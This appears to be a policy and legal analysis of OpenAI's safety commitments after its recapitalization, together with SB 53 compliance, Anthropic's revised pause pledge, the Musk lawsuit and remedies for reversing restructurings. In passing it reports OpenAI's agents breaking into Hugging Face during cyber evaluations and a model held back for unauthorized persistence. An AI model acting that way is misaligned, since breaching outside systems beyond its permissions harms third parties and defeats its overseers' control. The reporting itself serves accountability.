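OpenAI has two safety frameworks, and only the weaker one, the Frontier Governance Framework, exposes it to penalties under SB 53. Not For Private Gain (2026), the campaign that opposed the recapitalization, compared the two in a September update. The Preparedness Framework covers models that OpenAI uses only internally, provides for outside testing, and calls for a halt to further development when a model reaches critical capabilities. The Frontier Governance Framework mostly covers released models, does not call for a halt, and provides only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" on outside testing.

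OpenAI also fell behind on commitments it made in the Preparedness Framework itself. It had promised to review the document at least once a year and to update it before any model reached the critical level. It last updated the framework in April 2025. In August 2026 it announced that it would adopt new safeguards and revise the framework, but it had not updated the framework by 1 September, when it designated its Astra model critical for cyber capabilities.

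The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI has not followed the narrower framework either. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI failed to publish promised risk assessments, including one for loss of control. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian summary of that report, the framework requires a risk level from one to three in each of four categories, and the Midas Project found no such levels for GPT-5.6, its preview version or GPT-6 Astra.

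OpenAI denies breaking the law. It assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it calls the basis of its approach to the most serious risks. According to the Midas Project, that framework has no separate category for loss of control, the danger that OpenAI's agents demonstrated when they broke into Hugging Face in July. A court would have to decide whether one assessment can substitute for the other. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so if a court counted each of the three releases as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million.

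### The first year under the agreed conditions

Critics have published two assessments of how well OpenAI has kept the conditions of October 2025. Not For Private Gain rated 20 commitments in early September 2026. It judged five met, presumed another eight were being met, and called three potentially broken but none definitely broken. It rated one partly met and one uncertain, and the deadlines for the last two had not yet passed.

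The *OpenAI Report Card*, published around the deal's first anniversary, is harsher. Its publisher is probably EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition of California nonprofits that opposed the deal. The card mentions a letter that "we" sent to Attorney General Rob Bonta in May 2026, and it quotes a line about board oversight that nearly matches one in the Economic Security Project's summary of EyesOnOpenAI's letter from that month. A reviewer should confirm who published the card before citing it, because the coalition wants an independent charity to control the nonprofit's assets.

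According to the report card, OpenAI met the minimum governance requirements "but not the intent". The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board on 9 September 2026. He and Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), sit only on the nonprofit's board, while the other nine directors also sit on the company's. The card describes the appointment as last-minute, but it came seven weeks before the deadline. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said in Delaware Public Media's *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures* (2025) that having two people able to judge safety independently was "really critical".

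Christiano's appointment meets the condition as the Delaware Department of Justice describes it. California's version calls for a "current" director, which would exclude a newcomer if read strictly. But "current" could also mean in office at the deadline, and that reading still gives the state the independent director it wanted, so OpenAI has the better argument.

The condition on the company's own board is harder to assess. Not For Private Gain counts six of the board's nine directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including two who joined in July 2026 and run companies that are OpenAI customers. By the critics' standard, three directors would be independent, down from four of eight at closing. The memorandum leaves the decision about who is independent to the company's board, so the count alone does not establish a breach.

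The company must also publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. It had published none by early September 2026 and appears to have published none since. The memorandum sets no date for the first report, but a full year had passed on 28 October. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to explain which decisions count as "safety and security" and when the SSC has used its powers, and for confirmation that those powers will survive OpenAI's planned listing. The listing would not by itself end the contract behind the SSC's approval right, but a reviewer should look for changes to the contract and the charter in the months beforehand.

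### The committee's independence and resources

When the recapitalization closed, Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett expected the nonprofit's safety committee to have a "pretty active role", according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The best evidence that it has been active is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit. He said the committee had formally requested model delays twice, that its requests for information had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back.

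The testimony quoted in Not For Private Gain shows that the committee has used its power to delay releases, but not that it has done so under the new structure. The testimony gives no dates, and the committee already had this power before the recapitalization, as OpenAI (2025) explained in February of that year. Not For Private Gain treats the testimony as proof that OpenAI is keeping the condition, but both delays could have come before October 2025.

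The committee's independence is limited. OpenAI named four members in September 2024: Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Two years later, the last three were also directors of the company. On safety matters, they must put the mission first in both roles, but they may have to review decisions they helped make.

Paragraph 13 of the memorandum requires the company to supply staff and resources. Contrary to the report card, the memorandum does not require the Foundation to staff and resource the committee properly. To prove a breach of paragraph 13, the state would need evidence that the Foundation asked for staff and the company refused. If the Foundation never asked, the fault lies with its own directors, who might have breached their duties to the charity without breaching paragraph 13.

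Whether the nonprofit oversees the company in practice is still a serious concern. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit had anyone doing this work. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and still had no chief executive in September. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". His description leaves out the nonprofit's power to stop a release.

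The Hugging Face attack raised doubts about whether safety information reached the directors. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later, and the attack followed within a week.

Not For Private Gain cites these events as a possible breach of the directors' duty to consider only the mission on safety issues. That duty binds directors and committee members, but staff appear to have made these decisions. To establish a breach, a reviewer would need to show that directors knew of the warnings and gave weight to money or other interests. If nobody told the directors, the duty could not have affected the decisions, and the first thing to fix would be how OpenAI reports incidents to its boards.

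### The dispute over the word "safely"

According to the report card, OpenAI dropped explicit references to safety from the nonprofit's mission during the restructuring. *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*, an article in The Conversation by a scholar of nonprofit accountability, documents the change using tax returns. The 2023 mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The return for 2024, released in November 2025, left out "safely".

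The report card is right about OpenAI's tax return, but its evidence does not show that OpenAI changed its legal purpose. A charity's certificate of incorporation legally defines its mission, and the memorandum preserves the mission in OpenAI's certificate. Changing the certificate requires a formal amendment filed with the state of Delaware, whereas a charity can reword the mission description in its tax return without anyone's approval. On the day the deal closed, the Delaware Department of Justice described the nonprofit's mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Not For Private Gain found no public change to the mission since the restructuring and rated this commitment as met.

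The tax return still has some value as evidence because it shows how OpenAI chose to describe itself to the government. But it covers a period before the recapitalization, and Fortune counted six changes to the mission statement in nine years. In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) gave its mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", without the word "safely". Its 2018 charter already used the same wording.

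The mission's wording could matter in a dispute because directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety issues. If the mission did not mention safety, a director could argue that a risky release would benefit humanity overall. A reviewer can confirm the wording by ordering certified copies of the certificate from before and after the closing.

### Which safety teams closed, and when

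The report card's summary claims that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but the detailed text below it gives the period as "roughly two years", which fits the dates better.

| Team | Its work | Closed | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on controlling AI systems more capable than people | May 2024 | 17 months before the recapitalization |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on whether OpenAI and society were ready for AGI | October 2024 | A year before |
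| Mission Alignment | Explaining and promoting the mission | February 2026 | Under four months after |
| Preparedness | Testing for dangerous capabilities | Mid-2026, shortly before the Hugging Face attack, according to the report card | About eight months after |

Two of the four teams closed before the recapitalization, and the memorandum does not require OpenAI to keep any particular team. Closing a team may also just move its work elsewhere. When OpenAI closed Superalignment, it said it would spread the work across its research groups.

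That explanation needs checking. In July 2023 OpenAI promised Superalignment's research 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years, but the team lasted less than a year. A reviewer should ask what happened to each team's staff, computing power and authority to object to a release. The closure of Preparedness matters most because OpenAI must still run the tests in its framework, and someone must be responsible for them.

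### Training pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

Several of OpenAI's decisions in the second half of 2026 count in its favour. *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the company halted part of its work on Astra in August. On 18 August OpenAI said that many Astra training and evaluation workloads would stay paused until they met a stricter security standard.

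In late September OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models, and on 28 September it said it would hold back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against the risk of unauthorized behaviour.

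OpenAI made these decisions while preparing to list its shares, when delays are costly. They suggest that it was still willing to slow down after the recapitalization, but they do not show that the nonprofit's safeguards caused the delays. NPR attributes the GPT-6.1 decision to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers and does not mention the SSC. The clearest public sign of the committee's involvement came in July, after the Hugging Face attack had already caused harm, when OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation.

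It matters who ordered a pause, because a company that stops voluntarily can restart when it likes. If OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee ordered the pause, the company should need the committee's consent to resume. The committee may have been involved in private, so the Delaware and California attorneys general should use the regular meetings that OpenAI agreed to hold to ask who proposed each pause, whether the committee voted, and who can end it. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings said in 2025 that her office would monitor OpenAI every quarter and that she would sue if necessary.

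On 16 November 2026, the day California sued it over the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes rules for resolving disputes and publishing results. A reviewer should add these arrangements to the list of commitments and check whether the assessors would keep their access if another entity took over a model.

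### Anthropic's weaker pause pledge

Anthropic weakened a major safety commitment without restructuring. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, it committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place for a more dangerous model. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Transformer reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version also introduced public safety roadmaps and risk reports.

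Anthropic argues that a careful developer that stops alone may leave less careful ones in the lead. One objection is that competitors are likely to be close behind whenever the pressure to cut corners is greatest, so the pledge is now weakest at the times the public most needs it. Outsiders may learn more about the danger from the risk reports, but the reports do not oblige Anthropic to stop.

The five steps explain why Anthropic could do this so easily. The pledge was a voluntary policy, and no outsider had a contract to enforce. Under earlier versions of the policy, the board could amend it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which had no veto. Anthropic had the same legal form before and after the change, and it did not list its shares until nine months later. If it had listed in January 2026, critics might well have blamed the listing.

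### Safety policies at xAI and Inflection

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and 15 other companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit in February 2025. xAI published a draft that February and said a revised version would follow within three months. It bought the social network X in March, missed its May deadline for the revision and published the new version in August.

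xAI's merger may have distracted its managers, but other developers also fell short, including Meta, which had not gone through a similar merger. *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, in Journal of Cyber Policy, carries a press release from the group saying that ten of the 16 companies, including xAI, Meta and Mistral AI, did not publicly fulfil every part of the Seoul commitment. Los Angeles Times' *A safety report card ranks AI company efforts to protect humanity* (2025) quotes the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades developers, as finding that xAI and Meta "lack any commitments on monitoring and control".

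These assessments predate SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026, so they don't cover what the new owner did. The deal's structure left xAI's policies formally in place but gave SpaceX the power to replace them. The effect on xAI's statutory duties is clearer. The deal could add to xAI's duties under SB 53 but not reduce them, because SpaceX is now xAI's affiliate and SpaceX's revenue counts towards the law's threshold.

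Inflection signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July 2023. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's employees in March 2024, and two months later Inflection signed the Seoul commitment. It is not known to have published the framework it promised there.

One possible reason Inflection did not publish a safety framework is that it had lost its researchers. Another is that it had turned to selling AI services to businesses and no longer trained frontier models, so it had less need for a framework. Its former employees came under Microsoft's policies, and Microsoft published a framework in February 2025. The voluntary commitments did not require Microsoft to honour Inflection's promises.

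### Why a before-and-after comparison does not show cause

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave OpenAI a C, Anthropic a C+ and xAI a D. The December edition, published about five weeks after OpenAI's recapitalization, raised OpenAI to a C+ and left the other two grades unchanged. That rise alone is weak evidence that the recapitalization made OpenAI safer, and a lower grade after a restructuring should be read with the same caution.

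Other things changed at the same time. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, models became much better at hacking, and competition intensified. Some of the apparent decline may also reflect better information, since a trial, several investigations and new disclosure rules revealed facts that might otherwise have stayed private. The restructuring and the weaker safety policies can also share a cause. A developer that urgently needs money may change its legal form to attract investors and shorten safety tests to release products sooner.

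Comparing the developer with similar companies that did not restructure helps show whether the restructuring caused a change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that outside testers had 30 days with each new model before the restructuring and 12 days after it. If the period also fell at comparable developers, something other than the restructuring may explain the drop.

| | Before | After | Change |
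|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that restructured | 30 days | 12 days | −18 days |
| Average of similar developers that did not | 28 days | 14 days | −14 days |
| Difference | | | −4 days |

If the developer would otherwise have followed the same trend as the others, the restructuring would account for about four of the 18 lost days. That assumption is shaky because the industry has so few companies and they respond to each other. If the others shortened their tests because the first developer had done so, the comparison would understate the restructuring's effect.

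A reviewer can also ask whether the old structure would have prevented the change. OpenAI closed its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams while its nonprofit still managed the whole business, which weakens the claim that the recapitalization caused the later closures. Internal documents could strengthen that claim, for example an email in which a manager proposes closing a team to reassure new shareholders.

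An attorney general who enforces an agreed condition does not have to prove any of this. If OpenAI failed to publish the annual report, the state would need to show only that the company had promised one and that the deadline had passed.

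## Challenging or undoing a restructuring after it closes

A challenger usually has to go to court to get a payment to the charity, the return of a model, or any other remedy that goes beyond an agreed condition. The challenger needs standing, which is the legal right to bring the claim, and must sue before the deadline. Elon Musk persuaded a federal judge that he had standing to sue over OpenAI's move towards profit, but he lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late.

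### Who may sue and how long they have

| Challenger | Claim | Deadline | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general | Enforcing a charitable trust or recovering a charity's property | Ten years after the claim arose (Government Code, section 12596) | Any promise the office made not to object |
| Donor | Breach of charitable trust | Three years in Musk's case | Standing |
| Creditor | Voidable transfer | Generally four years, sometimes longer for intentional transfers, with a limit of seven in California | The debtor must owe them money or face a claim from them |
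| Shareholder of a public benefit corporation (PBC) | Failure to balance profit with the public benefit | Usually three years, which Delaware courts apply by analogy | The minimum shareholding in section 367 |
| Investor who bought shares in an offering | False statement in the registration statement | One year after discovering it, and at most three years after the offering | Wins money, not a change to the deal |
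| Federal competition agency | Harm to competition under the Clayton Act | No fixed deadline for an order to sell | Proving the harm years later |

California's attorney general has ten years to sue, far longer than a donor has. OpenAI announced its capped-profit company in March 2019. If a claim over the assets that the nonprofit transferred arose then, the office could sue until March 2029. It could sue over the October 2025 recapitalization until October 2035, although the attorney general agreed not to object to that deal as long as the conditions hold.

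A dissenting director of a charity may also be able to sue. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians* (1964), California's Supreme Court let a minority of a charity's trustees challenge the majority. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), it held that a director who sues while in office can continue the suit after losing the seat. Both cases involved California charities, but OpenAI (2025) argued in a court motion that section 5142 of the Corporations Code, the state's main statute on such suits, does not cover a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware.

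Under Section 367 of the Delaware General Corporation Law, shareholders can sue to enforce a PBC's balancing duty only if they own at least 2% of its shares or, if it is listed, shares worth at least $2 million. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, 2% is about $17 billion of shares, but $2 million will be enough if OpenAI lists. Anthropic has already listed, and at its opening price of $111.50 an investor would need about 18,000 shares. Shareholders can combine their holdings, but they must own the shares on the day they sue.

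A case that meets the threshold is still hard to win, because section 365 protects directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. A shareholder would have a better chance against directors who never discussed a model's dangers than against directors who discussed them before releasing the model. Because OpenAI's rule that directors consider only the mission on safety comes from its charter, a shareholder could argue that section 367 does not limit suits over it.

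### How Musk's case reached trial

Musk gave about $38 million to support OpenAI in its early years. He sued in a California state court on 29 February 2024 but withdrew the case in June, the day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it. He filed a new case in federal court on 5 August. He and xAI eventually brought 26 claims against OpenAI and its executives. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed many of them before trial.

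Musk's central claim was breach of charitable trust. He said he had given the money on the understanding that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. He said Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, broke that trust by moving its technology and staff into a for-profit company. He also claimed that they had unjustly enriched themselves and that Microsoft had knowingly helped.

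OpenAI replied that Musk had no standing because he had not given it the cash directly. The money had passed through donor-advised funds, which take ownership of a gift and let the donor only advise on its use, and through a fiscal sponsor that collected donations for OpenAI. OpenAI also argued that his gifts had no specific restrictions and that California lets donors enforce a charitable trust only if they kept a right to get the property back.

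The judge ruled in January 2026 that Musk's use of an intermediary did not deprive him of standing. She wrote that a contrary rule would "significantly reduce the enforcement of a large swath of charitable trusts", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). Musk could therefore go to trial even though California had refused to let him sue on the public's behalf. Other donors can cite the ruling, but it is one trial judge's reading of state law, and an appeals court could disagree.

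### A three-week trial that did not reach the merits

The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Musk's lawyers relied on 2015 messages in which Musk told Altman that governance was "critical" and Altman proposed a "pure play" nonprofit, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). They also confronted Brockman with his private journal. In a 2017 note that the judge had quoted in January, he wrote that if OpenAI became a "b-corp" three months later, "then it was a lie" to say it was committed to the nonprofit. Altman's stakes in OpenAI's business partners also came up.

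OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk himself had wanted to control a for-profit OpenAI or merge it into Tesla. They said his donations were too general to create a trust and that OpenAI had spent them years earlier. They also pointed to the nonprofit's roughly $200 billion stake in the business. Two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit entity, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

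On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had brought both claims too late. Under the verdict form, they had to stop there, so they did not decide whether a charitable trust existed, whether OpenAI had broken it, or whether Microsoft had helped. They also did not rule on OpenAI's defence that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire away its staff.

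The jury was advisory because the judge decides equitable claims such as breach of trust. She accepted the findings the same day, said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported them, and confirmed her acceptance in a written order on 20 May.

Each side claimed more than the verdict supports. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, said the jury had found that Musk's stories were "not facts", according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Musk said there was no question that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. The court ruled on neither claim. It also made no finding about safety, because the judge repeatedly excluded evidence about the dangers of AI.

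### When Musk's time ran out

Musk had three years to bring the charitable-trust claim and two to bring the unjust-enrichment claim, so the cut-off dates, counted back from the federal filing, were 5 August 2021 and 5 August 2022. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports a third cut-off, November 2021, which fits the claim against Microsoft because Musk added the company to the case three years later, in November 2024.

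| Date | Event | Within three years of filing? |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | Musk receives assurances that Altman and Brockman want to keep the nonprofit | No |
| February 2018 | He leaves the board | No |
| March 2019 | Altman sends him a draft announcement of the for-profit company; Musk asks it to say that he has no financial interest | No |
| July 2019 | OpenAI announces a $1 billion investment by Microsoft | No |
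| September 2020 | Musk writes on Twitter that OpenAI is "essentially captured by Microsoft" | No |
| Late 2022 to early 2023 | Microsoft's $10 billion investment, which Musk says made him realize what had happened | Yes |
| 5 August 2024 | He files the federal lawsuit | |

The parties disputed which event started the limitations period. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or that he could not have known of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment. This argument has some force, because in 2019 the nonprofit still managed the business and had a claim to the profits above the caps. A donor might reasonably have tolerated that structure and objected only when it changed.

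In California, the time limit for a fraud claim can start running when someone learns facts that should prompt an investigation, even if they don't know the whole story. OpenAI argued that Musk knew enough in 2019, and claimed in its motion that his own testimony showed he had been suspicious as early as 2017. The judge had refused to decide the timing before trial because the two sides disagreed about the facts. The jury then accepted OpenAI's account.

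Musk lost about five months by withdrawing his state lawsuit, but this probably did not change the outcome. If the February 2024 filing had counted, the three-year period would have reached back only to the end of February 2021, well after the for-profit was created.

Restructuring in stages can protect a company from legal challenges, because people who wait to see where a series of small changes leads may miss the deadline to challenge the first one. A reviewer should record the deadline for each step separately, and can ask the company for a tolling agreement, which pauses the time limit while they negotiate.

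Musk has said he will appeal, but the case is still before the trial court. On 19 May his lawyers asked for a separate final judgment that would let them appeal immediately. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese-language account citing filings up to 10 August, reports that the judge had not ruled on the request and that Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. Antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft and OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending, and the court had appointed a mediator. xAI's appeal to the Ninth Circuit is in a different case, about trade secrets.

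An appeals court would review the judge's decision, not the jury's advisory verdict. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, said an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court (Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026)). Musk's appeal would still be difficult, because appeals courts overturn a judge's findings of fact only for clear error.

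### What a court can order

The least disruptive remedy is a court order to comply with an existing agreement. For example, if OpenAI failed to publish an annual report required by its agreement with California, a judge could order it to publish the report without affecting anyone's shares. This remedy gives the challenger only what the parties had already agreed to.

An injunction orders a party to stop doing something or, less often, to take a particular step. Before a deal closes, a preliminary injunction can keep the assets where they are until trial. A judge denied Musk's request for one in March 2025. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she wrote that whether a charitable trust existed "remains a toss-up", so Musk had not shown that he was likely to win. Fortune (2025) reported that at a hearing the previous month she had also called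 it a "stretch" to claim that he would be irreparably harmed.

A public official may find it easier to get an injunction. California's Supreme Court held in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983) that when a law expressly allows a government body to seek an injunction, and the government is reasonably likely to win, courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can then try to prove otherwise. After closing, an injunction can still stop the next step, such as a transfer of model weights to another affiliate.

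A court could also leave the new structure in place and order a payment to the charity. Musk wanted more than $130 billion to go to OpenAI's nonprofit (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). His expert, C. Paul Wazzan, traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations. Wazzan had testified for about an hour in the separate remedies phase when the clerk announced that the jury had a verdict, so the court never ruled on his figure.

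A cash payment of $134 billion would exceed the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March 2026. If the company instead issued the nonprofit $134 billion of new shares at that round's price, the nonprofit's stake would rise from an estimated 22% to about 33%. All other shareholders' stakes would shrink, including those of investors who had bought shares only that year. The new shares would make the nonprofit richer, but they would not by themselves restore its former power to manage the business.

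Musk also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their leadership roles. Under section 225 of the Delaware General Corporation Law, the Court of Chancery can remove a director for breaching the duty of loyalty only after a court has found the breach on the merits or convicted the director of a related felony. A ruling that a claim came too late would not be enough. At OpenAI's for-profit company, the nonprofit can remove directors without going to court.

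Returning assets to their previous owner is more disruptive, because the court has to reverse both sides of the deal. A charity that gets its technology back normally has to give up the shares it received in return. When reversing the deal is impractical, a court can award money based on what the assets are now worth.

Divestiture forces an owner to sell a business or shares. It can come decades after the deal. The chemical company DuPont bought a large stake in General Motors between 1917 and 1919. The government sued in 1949, and the Supreme Court ordered DuPont to sell in 1961. But delay can weaken the government's case. In November 2025 a federal judge rejected the FTC's attempt to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp, which it had bought in 2012 and 2014, because the agency had not proved that Meta still had a monopoly.

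### Why a developer's assets are hard to return

A company can return a set of model weights and keep a copy. A court can order it to delete the copy, but someone must then search its servers, backups and cloud accounts. The company may also have used the model to train or improve others. The FTC dealt with a similar problem in 2021, when it made the photo app Everalbum delete photos it had misused and the models it had built with them. But a frontier developer's later models may combine disputed technology with years of legitimate work, so an order to delete them all could destroy far more than the challenger lost.

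Courts cannot order employees to return to the nonprofit, because Section 3390 of California's Civil Code prevents a judge from making someone work for a particular employer. The state also generally does not enforce noncompete agreements. A nonprofit that won back its models might therefore have nobody who could run or improve them.

New investors make a restructuring even harder to undo. Many will have paid a fair price without knowing of any wrongdoing, and voidable transfer law protects buyers who acted in good faith and gave reasonably equivalent value. Suppliers and customers will also have signed contracts with the new company.

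These difficulties have grown at OpenAI. Its nonprofit transferred assets in 2019, before GPT-3 existed. The code and models from that time would be nearly worthless to a charity now, and investors paid for most of what came later. A court would have to decide how much of today's value came from the original assets, which is why Musk needed an expert to trace that value.

### Meta's purchase of Manus

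China has forced at least a partial reversal of Meta's acquisition of Manus, whose AI agent carries out tasks such as research and coding. Meta agreed in December 2025 to pay more than $2 billion for the company, after its Chinese founders had moved the business to Singapore. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) reports that Manus had closed its offices in China, but IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*, citing The New York Times, places its developers in Beijing and Wuhan at the time of the deal. Their location matters because China reportedly based its authority on where Manus had developed the technology.

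Chinese agencies began reviewing Meta's acquisition of Manus in January 2026, and in March they barred two Manus co-founders from leaving the country. In April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, prohibited the foreign investment and "required the relevant parties to cancel the acquisition transaction". The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*, which draws on the Financial Times, quotes the order and reports that the deal had already closed and that Meta had put Manus's technology into some of its products. A person briefed on the NDRC's thinking told the Financial Times that the order was more of a warning, because "it's hard to unwind a done deal".

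By June, Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus (Lee, 2026, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*). On 11 August, Manus announced that it would operate independently again (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026). The reversal also burdened customers, because Manus planned to delete user data generated after 29 December 2025 and told affected users to make backups.

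These steps show that the businesses stopped operating together, which is easier to confirm than a full return to the position before the sale. To assess that, a reviewer would also need to know who owns the shares now, how much of the price Meta got back, and whether Meta deleted the code it had put into its own products. Even if all of this were reversed, Meta's engineers would still have the knowledge they gained from Manus.

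Undoing a frontier developer's deal would probably be harder than undoing the Manus deal. Manus built its agent largely on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, so it had no frontier weights of its own to recover. Manus and its buyer had also been together for only a few months. China could put personal pressure on the founders, which an American court normally could not do because American judges rely mainly on fines and contempt orders.

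### Choosing between conditions and a lawsuit

A reviewer who has doubts about a deal can object before it closes, agree to conditions, or let it close and sue later if something goes wrong. The choice depends largely on which parts of the deal a court could reverse. Money can usually be returned, and shareholders can replace directors. It is much harder to recover copied weights, bring back staff who have left or undo a release, so a reviewer should deal with those risks before closing.

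Suppose a restructuring would cost a charity $10 billion. If a later lawsuit had a 50% chance of success and a court could restore only 40% of the loss, the charity would recover $2 billion on average, before legal costs. A condition negotiated before closing that reliably prevented $4 billion of the loss would be worth twice as much. The lawsuit would be better only if the condition were weak or hard to monitor, or if getting it meant giving up a much stronger claim.

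In exchange for conditions, a reviewer may have to promise not to object to the restructuring, as California did. An office that makes this promise should limit it to the facts it knows and keep its right to sue over anything the company hid.

The reviewer can make a later lawsuit more useful by requiring the developer to keep the transferred business separate for a set period, to give the nonprofit its own copy of the weights and code, and to pause the deadline for legal claims. The agreement can also fix a remedy in advance, such as extra shares for the charity if the company breaks a safety condition. New investors would then know about that risk when deciding what to pay.

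California's 21 days' notice of a change of control gives the reviewer time to seek an injunction only if it already has the contracts, the valuation and an expert. The reviewer should sue before closing, even with incomplete evidence, if the deal would put the model weights beyond a court's reach and the developer refuses workable conditions. If the main risk is that the price was too low, the reviewer can let the deal close and sue for the difference, as long as the buyer will still be able to pay.
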